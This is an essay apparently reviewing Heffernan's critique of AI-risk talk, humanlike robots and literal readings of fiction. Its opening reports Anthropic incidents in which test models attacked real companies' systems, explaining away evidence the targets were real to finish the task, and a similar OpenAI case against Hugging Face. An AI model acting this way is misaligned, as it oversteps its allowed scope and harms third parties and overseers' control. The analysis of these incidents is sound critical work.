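The two recurring problems Anthropic identified were biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. One model stopped once it accepted that the systems were real, while another recognised a real company and carried on, assuming that the exercise allowed it. When Anthropic altered the record of the worst incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

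The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they did. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This doesn't show how often models misbehave, because in most of those runs the model probably had nothing real to break into.

This supports one part of the case for worrying, that a capable system can do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal and ignoring reasons to stop. Nothing here resembles HAL or comes close to extinction. But the evidence comes from records of what machines did, so Heffernan's objection about fiction does not apply to it. A better objection would be that Anthropic was assessing its own product. The company has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

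Some critics think this whole vocabulary excuses the companies. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argue that the hacking incidents resulted from poor security, and that speaking of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product. According to a commentary in *Fortune* (2026), such language is convenient for the companies because the public may forget the people responsible if it believes in autonomous agents.

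The best example comes from the newsletter Cybernetic Forests and concerns a similar incident at OpenAI. Newspapers reported that OpenAI's models "went rogue" and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The System From Nowhere*, an essay in the newsletter, criticizes these headlines for leaving out OpenAI's decisions to remove the model's cybersecurity blocks and to test it on a machine with a live network connection. A companion essay, *Models Don't Go Rogue*, grew out of an appearance on *The Data Fix*, the podcast that had interviewed Heffernan that June.

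The critics are right about the headlines. Anthropic itself believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But an open connection explains how a model could reach a real company, not why it kept attacking one. There was something wrong with both the test environments and the model, and Anthropic is responsible for both.

Anthropic also did not blame the model at first. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which is roughly Gebru and Bender's view. It changed its mind in September, after further study. Admitting that its model reasons badly seems unlikely to help Anthropic escape blame for making it.

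Gebru also objects on political grounds. In the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that executives market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, and called the result "regulatory capture". Executives could do this even if the risk were real, and letting them write the rules would then be even worse.

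### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Heffernan's complaint about distraction is common. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* urged readers in 2023 to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. For years, both sides had almost no data on whether talk of doomsday distracts from present risks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 3,000, half of them British, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The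 researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated AI's risks. If extinction warnings distract people, those who had just read them should have been less worried than the control group about risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

On the whole, the extinction headlines did not distract participants from immediate harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

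One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). It may have been chance, since the larger third experiment found no such drop and Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough to expect a few odd results. They also realised after the first experiment that their question about capability mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, and they changed the questions. They are more careful in the text than in the title, reporting no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

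These are good experiments, but they test a weaker claim than Heffernan's. They measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, not after three years of coverage. More importantly, Heffernan is mainly worried about institutions. A person can worry about superintelligence and copyright at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on one are unavailable for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, makes the same distinction and treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

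The only evidence on whether extinction warnings distract governments is a few conflicting examples. Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models, much as Heffernan would have predicted. A few months later, the European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes rules on biometric surveillance and automated decisions about jobs and credit. Settling the question would require counting hearings, grants and investigations before and after May 2023, and estimating what would have happened without the warnings. For now, the claim that the warnings distract governments is unproven, though they probably don't distract the public.

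The two kinds of harm may also overlap more than the argument assumes. Another respondent in the survey of AI experts thought it was a misconception that catastrophe must come from rogue AI, because harms to society could also accumulate slowly. On this view, much of Heffernan's list would count as existential risk.

### Guilt and displacement

In psychoanalysis, displacement means moving a feeling from its real object to a safer one, as when a man who is angry with his employer shouts at his children. Heffernan thinks that "true believers" in AI risk displace responsibility in this way. In her view, they know at some level that their industry damages the world but cannot admit it, so they imagine a machine that will do the damage.

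If the theory is right, worry about AI should be strongest among people with the most to feel guilty about, and it should ease when they admit the damage. Reminding engineers of their data centres' emissions should make them more afraid of superintelligence, at least if they avoid the subject. A psychologist could test these predictions, but Heffernan has not, and she offers no interviews or other evidence about any believer's state of mind.

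The existing evidence is unfavourable to Heffernan's argument. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, though Meta builds the same sort of data centres as the companies whose leaders did. Climate scientists, who are unlikely to disavow climate change, also signed. The Center for AI Safety also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatens humanity's future, so the concern is not confined to people who run AI companies.

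A defender could answer each of these points, perhaps by saying that Meta's executives deny their guilt more successfully or that ordinary Americans feel guilty about their cars. But with enough answers like these, no evidence could count against the theory, and it would stop being a claim about anyone in particular. An engineer could just as easily suggest that English professors displace their anxiety about falling enrolments onto the AI industry, and that would not help us decide whether Heffernan is right.

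Heffernan's explanation leaves little room for honest belief. She allows for cynics who use the fear of extinction and for believers who are defending themselves against guilt, but not for people who read the arguments and found them convincing, as Hinton and Bengio say they did.

Heffernan's idea works much better as literary criticism. She notices that technology executives who treat the living world as something to control now imagine a machine controlling them. This is a sharp reading of what they fear and why the story appeals to them, and it can be right regardless of what is going on in their unconscious.

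### Climate science and the cost of data centres

Heffernan says climate scientists have spent decades tracing real environmental damage, including extreme weather and species loss, to an economy built on petroleum, and have met "resistance, deferral, and denial". Over the same period, she says, people who offered fiction in place of proof have attracted billions of dollars.

Heffernan is right that the evidence for global warming is stronger than the evidence for extinction by AI. Climate scientists have temperature records, ice cores and a physical mechanism understood since the nineteenth century, and nobody has anything comparable for extinction by AI. This is a good reason to be much more confident about global warming, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk from AI, because a new technology cannot have a long record of observations and people have to judge it on whatever evidence they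 can get.

Her account of funding is less fair. She says that venture capital financed intelligent machines "instead of" proven technologies such as renewable energy, heat pumps and electric trains. In 2023, when she was writing, the International Energy Agency expected the world to invest about $1.7 trillion in clean energy that year, many times the amount invested in AI. Climate policy has also had more powerful opponents than transhumanists, most obviously oil companies.

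Heffernan told Saint Mary's University in 2022 that data, often called the new oil, resembles older technology like the car in how much it consumes resources, and that the industry also produces electronic waste and carbon emissions. Her figure for water, 3 to 5 million gallons a day for a typical data centre, is too high. In 2025 the International Energy Agency put the consumption of a 100-megawatt American data centre, which is a large one, at about 2 million litres (530,000 gallons) a day, between a tenth and a fifth of Heffernan's figure.

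National totals are even stronger evidence against her figure. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. At 3 to 5 million gallons a day each, ten to sixteen centres would have used all of it, and the country has thousands. Power stations use much more water to generate the centres' electricity, but including it would still leave the average far below her figure. Companies have built much bigger sites since, and a few may well need millions of gallons a day, which is a serious problem for a dry town that has to supply one.

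Electricity use would have been stronger evidence for Heffernan's case. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Generating that electricity from coal or gas adds to the warming that she accuses the industry of ignoring.

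## Humanlike robots and the language of machine intelligence

Heffernan borrows the words "orga" and "mecha" from the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* to distinguish living beings from robots, a distinction she thinks the robotics industry blurs for profit. A robot can widen its eyes, quicken its breath and say it loves someone without feeling anything. If people believe the feeling is real, the robot becomes easier to sell, and they think less about the company and the workers behind it.

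This habit extends to robots that don't look human. Shakey looked like a stack of office equipment on wheels, but *Life* magazine called it the "first electronic person" in 1970, as Salon (2020) recalled.

### Ava and the photocopier

Heffernan's own chapter in *Cyborg Futures* is about literal readings of fiction and how they influence science, with *Ex Machina* as its main example. In the film, Nathan, the head of a search company, has built a robot called Ava with a woman's face. He invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote laboratory to test it. Nathan wants to know whether Caleb will come to believe Ava has a mind even though he can see it is a machine. Ava persuades Caleb to help it escape, then leaves him locked in.

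A literal reader of *Ex Machina* sees a forecast of machines that outwit their makers. Someone who reads the film as Heffernan recommends might ask what kind of company Nathan runs, given that he owns the data and the building and keeps earlier robot women in his wardrobes. It is still reasonable for the literal reader to ask whether a machine could talk a person into helping it. Researchers can test that, but the film is no evidence either way.

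Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wrote the volume's chapter on demystifying the intelligent machine. The chapter discusses the role of gender in Turing's imitation game, which most summaries omit. In Turing's first version, a man pretends to be a woman, and a machine then takes the man's place. Gender is also relevant to the test in *Ex Machina*, where the examiner is a lonely young man and flirting is the machine's most effective tactic.

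Suchman's doubts about intelligent machines go back to a photocopier that was supposed to act as an expert on its own use. Suchman (2021) published a 1986 talk about this copier in *Talk with Machines, Redux*. The copier prompted users to say what they wanted, inferred a goal from their answers and matched the goal to a stored plan. It could detect only actions that changed its state, such as pressing a button or taking paper out of a tray. When it detected one, it located the action in the plan and displayed the next instruction.

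Suchman filmed pairs of first-time users, because two people working together have to say aloud what they think is happening. She then arranged the transcripts in four columns:

- what the users said and did that the machine could not detect
- the actions it could detect
- what it displayed in response
- the designer's reasons for that response.

Most of the information needed to understand the users' behaviour was in the first column. She said the machine had access to their actions through a "pin-hole". Someone who pressed the right button for the wrong reason would presumably have received the next instruction as if nothing were wrong.

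People easily overlook such gaps. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a family of programs that answered typed messages largely by rearranging them, and some users thought they were typing to a colleague. Suchman connects this with work by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had students ask a supposed counsellor for advice. The counsellor's yes-or-no answers were random, but the students found sensible advice in them.

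Suchman's diagnosis was excellent for a 1980s photocopier, but it fits current systems less well because a language model receives what users say, which was the richest material in her first column. Her warning about evidence still holds. Since ELIZA could give an impression of understanding with so little, that impression is weak evidence by itself, and a fair test of a machine has to use tasks where success can't depend on a generous listener supplying the meaning.

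### Cheap labour in *R.U.R.*

Heffernan thinks engineers could have learned from Karel Čapek's use of artificial people in *R.U.R.* In her reading, old Rossum wants to dethrone God by making humans but produces only short-lived monstrosities. Young Rossum, an engineer, leaves out everything a worker does not need and gets "the cheapest labour". Harry Domin, the director of the robot factory, believes that "any acceleration constitutes progress" and promises a paradise without poverty or work. Heffernan compares him to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 about "turbocharging the economy". In the play, the factory's owners grow rich, workers lose their jobs, governments use robots as soldiers, and the human world ends.

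The comparison gives a reader some good questions to ask about Altman's promise, such as who will own the machines.

Heffernan notes that Čapek's robots are organic, not mechanical, though Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, liken them to the silvery, metallic figures people imagine today. In the play's final scene, two of the robots fall in love, and the last surviving human sends them off as a new Adam and Eve. Heffernan finds hope in this return of love, tears and laughter, "none of which can be mechanically computed", even though the lovers are themselves robots.

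Heffernan's interpretation is the better one, but it requires reading Čapek's robots as a metaphor for workers throughout. On that reading, the ending makes sense because the owners wrongly thought they had bought labour without people. If the robots stand for machines, however, Čapek has let a factory product come to life, and an engineer could quote him against Heffernan.

Nyholm et al. see a resemblance between Čapek's factory and the Tesla Bot, a humanoid robot that Elon Musk announced in August 2021 for work in Tesla's plants. A person dressed as the robot danced at the announcement.

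### The robot who thinks stories are real

In *A.I.*, Monica and Henry's son lies in cryogenic suspension, and Henry's employer gives them a robot boy called David to try out. Monica activates the program that makes David love her. Then her son recovers, David nearly drowns him by accident, and she abandons the robot in a wood. She has read David *Pinocchio*, and although she tells him stories aren't real, he insists they are and sets out to find the Blue Fairy so that she can make him a real boy.

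Heffernan suggests that David resembles the AI industry, which also can't tell fiction from fact. His maker, Professor Hobby, has less excuse for this confusion. Early in the film, Hobby stabs a secretary robot in the hand, shows his staff the machinery behind its face and proposes to build a robot that can love. Later he lures David to his headquarters in flooded Manhattan by advertising a book on how a robot can become human. There David finds rows of boxed copies of himself, ready for shipment. Hobby's company makes money from the promise of turning mecha into orga, which he cannot do.

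For Heffernan, the film keeps reminding its audience that David "can perform but not feel". When David eats spinach to imitate his human brother, his face sags and technicians have to clean his circuits. He tells Monica that it doesn't hurt, and she steps back in distress. This is good evidence that David feels no pain when someone opens his chest, but it doesn't show that he can't feel grief, and most of the film encourages viewers to think he can.

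Heffernan offers a second reading, in which the robots stand for a dehumanised underclass. The two readings conflict at the Flesh Fair, where a crowd destroys robots for entertainment but sides with David when he begs for his life. The crowd is right to have mercy if David represents a refugee, but if he is a product imitating fear, it has fallen for a sales technique.

A film can support both readings, and a critic who values ambiguity should welcome that. But such a film can't settle what machines are able to feel. Using *A.I.* as proof that machines feel nothing would also mean reading it literally.

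### Sophia and Jibo

Heffernan's essay does not mention Sophia, the best-known humanlike robot of the past decade. Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, designed the robot's face to resemble Audrey Hepburn's. Sophia appeared on the cover of a fashion magazine, spoke at the United Nations and beat the television host Jimmy Fallon at rock-paper-scissors. Much of what it said in public was text loaded in advance, and software matched its expressions and pauses to the words.

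In October 2017 the robot Sophia appeared at an investment conference in Riyadh. Propped behind a podium, it told the audience that it was always happy among smart people who were also rich and powerful. The CNBC presenter Andrew Ross Sorkin then announced that it had become a Saudi citizen, and the crowd cheered (GBH, *Saudi Arabia Has a New Citizen*, 2017). *Saudi Arabia’s Newest Citizen Is a Robot* (Korosec, 2017) reported that no country had given a machine citizenship before.

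Many people objected that Sophia now had more rights than Saudi women. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Saudi Arabia Giving a Robot Citizenship Is Firing People Up* reported this objection while calling the robot "she" and crediting it with "advanced artificial intelligence". Hanson Robotics did not treat Sophia as a citizen, since it continued to own and exhibit the robot.

Ben Goertzel, the company's chief scientist, conceded that Sophia might not be true AI but called it a work of art, according to The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017). This is a decent defence, and close to what Heffernan might say about any humanlike robot, but it would be more persuasive if the company had presented Sophia as a work of art in Riyadh.

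The crowd cheered, but it's unclear whether many people in the hall believed they were watching a person. The stunt could work without fooling anyone, since the government got to look modern and the company got worldwide publicity. In this case, Heffernan's point about selling seems stronger than her point about confusion.

Heffernan criticizes the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal by name. Breazeal directs a personal robots group at the MIT Media Lab and was among the researchers Kubrick consulted about the film *A.I.* Heffernan describes her "emotional" robots as military-funded and inspired by *Star Wars*, and places her in Turing's tradition because she compares AI to a child.

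Breazeal's best-known robot, a mechanical head called Kismet, shows what "emotional" can mean in practice. Its software tracked a few drives, including one for company. When nobody interacted with Kismet, that drive went unsatisfied and the software produced a sad expression. "Emotional" describes the robot's face well, but this mechanism doesn't justify using the word to describe an experience.

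Breazeal also had a commercial interest in social robots. Her article *Why social robots will change your life*, which called social robotics "transformative" and "revolutionary", first appeared on the blog of Jibo, a company she had founded and was running. Its product was "the world's first family robot". The company failed, and in 2019 its robots told their owners that the servers they relied on would soon shut down. Two years earlier, Heffernan had asked whether people should put a companion robot on the curb when a new model comes out, but Jibo's owners had even less say in losing theirs.

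Borrowing from *Star Wars* is not obviously a fault. In *Reading Robots*, DeFalco (2025), also a literary scholar, accepts that engineers take ideas from films and novels and wants to help them do it better. She treats every robot, real or fictional, as a designed object that people can interpret. In the film *I Am Mother* (2019), for example, a hulking metal robot with a gentle female voice raises a girl. DeFalco argues that the robot cares for the girl without caring about her, which is close to Heffernan's distinction between performing and feeling.

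DeFalco hopes that critics and engineers can use such readings together when they design robots for care. DeFalco's approach is probably more useful than Heffernan's to someone who has to build such a robot, but it is less useful to someone who suspects that a particular robot should not exist.

### People who know it is a machine

Heffernan's own account of cinema suggests a reply to her. She says that a film audience knows the actors are performing and still responds to the characters as if they were real. In *Social Robots* (2023), the philosopher Paula Sweeney proposes that people treat robots in much the same way. In her "fictional dualism" model, a user adds a fictional character, with wants and needs, to a physical machine. Attachment to this character is as natural as attachment to one in a novel, and it gives the robot no claim to moral consideration.

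Heffernan could accept nearly all of this. For Kermode, a fiction becomes a myth when people forget that it is a fiction, and the users Sweeney describes have not forgotten. The remaining disagreement is about how many real users keep that awareness.

Prescott and Robillard (2021), in *Are friends electric?*, think people cope well with humanlike robots. They point out that nobody worries much about cuddly toys or accuses actors of deceit, and that a person can see a robot as both a designed machine and a social partner. They cite research in which people more readily attributed intentions than experiences to robots.

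But they also report that young children and older people with cognitive impairment have sometimes been unsure whether a robot was alive. These are two of the groups that companies and researchers most want to build companions for. In another study they cite, children rated an expressive robot called Zeno as more like a machine when they saw an operator press a button on its chest than when a remote command started the same behaviour. People's beliefs about a robot therefore depend partly on what its makers let them see, so Heffernan is right to pay attention to the makers.

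Companion robots may be worth having even if some users misunderstand them. In a care home study, Sony's robot dog Aibo reduced loneliness about as much as a real dog did. In a randomized pilot trial, 54 children received a robot bear, a version of the bear on a tablet or an ordinary plush bear, and those with the robot expressed the most joy. The trial supports the claim that such a robot can cheer up a child, but a hidden person teleoperated the bear, so the trial is also an example of the hidden labour Heffernan describes.

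The overall evidence is weaker. Prescott and Robillard cite a review of 95 studies of robots for older people, most of which reported some potential to improve positive emotions, but only two of which reported less loneliness. A narrower review of randomized trials found improvements in individual trials, including in anxiety and loneliness, but no robust effect when the results were combined. Both sets of reviewers called for more rigorous studies. By 2021, there was reason to try a robot seal or dog with someone who wanted one, but little reason for a care home to cut its staff. Calling all use of these robots deception would dismiss the enjoyment a lonely person can get from one.

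### The case for "computational intelligence"

In her Toronto project, Heffernan extended her objection from robots to the name of the field. She told Johnston that John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", later regretted it and wished he had chosen "computational intelligence". Computation is calculation with numbers or quantities, and she thinks the word would have shown how limited a range of intelligence the field covers and discouraged people from equating humans with machines, an equation that leaves out life.

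"Computational intelligence" might well have been a better name, though engineers have since given it to a narrower field. However, "computational" describes how a machine works, not the limits of its abilities, and applies to both a pocket calculator and a system that writes proofs.

Two proofs from 2026 make this hard to ignore. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is extremely hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the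 conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Suchman's explanation for ELIZA, that people supply missing sense out of politeness, does not apply to these proofs, because a computer can check them line by line. Heffernan may be right that the causes are only more data, faster computing and better algorithms, but that does not make the result any less of an intellectual achievement.

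Heffernan's *Apocalyptica* essay offers her a better reply. In it, she says the industry prizes speed, calculation, games with a winner and the correct answer, and takes the chess prodigy as its model of genius. She calls this kind of intelligence useful but limited. Mathematics has correct answers, so the proofs fit her description. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners, 25 in all, accept that AI can now solve major problems but say that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Even so, AI has settled questions that the best mathematicians could not, so "limited" considerably understates its ability.

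*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) announced that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Suchman would probably want to know how far the factory had been arranged to suit the robot. She told the New Statesman that she wants to "recover the differences between humans and machines", and the magazine noted that machines struggle in complex, unpredictable places. The AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, which introduces a conversation with her, contrasts data from closed worlds with open environments that engineers may have to rearrange. Success on a production line, which is a fairly closed world, shows that a robot can do useful physical work but not how it would manage in a stranger's kitchen.

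None of these results is evidence of life or feeling. A proof is valid whether or not the system that found it experienced anything, and a robot can pack car parts without feeling bored. A language model's statements about its own feelings are also weak evidence, because it learned to write from people who have feelings and often write about them. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded from conversations with the company's LaMDA model that it was a sentient person. He should have considered Heffernan's distinction between performing and feeling.

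Heffernan observes that machines are not alive, but this doesn't prove that they cannot feel. That conclusion also requires the claim that only living things can have experiences, which some philosophers accept and others reject.

In her project, she asks about intelligence, creativity and ethics together, but they need separate answers. A lifeless machine can do work that takes a person great intelligence, and if Moshkovitz is right, it can produce something new. Ethics is harder because it includes being accountable for one's actions. Nyholm et al. discuss an imagined care robot that gives an old woman bad advice about dressing for the weather. She falls ill, her family complains, and the company refers them to the small print, under which customers use the robot at their own risk. The family can't usefully blame the robot, so they need a law that lets them hold the company responsible.
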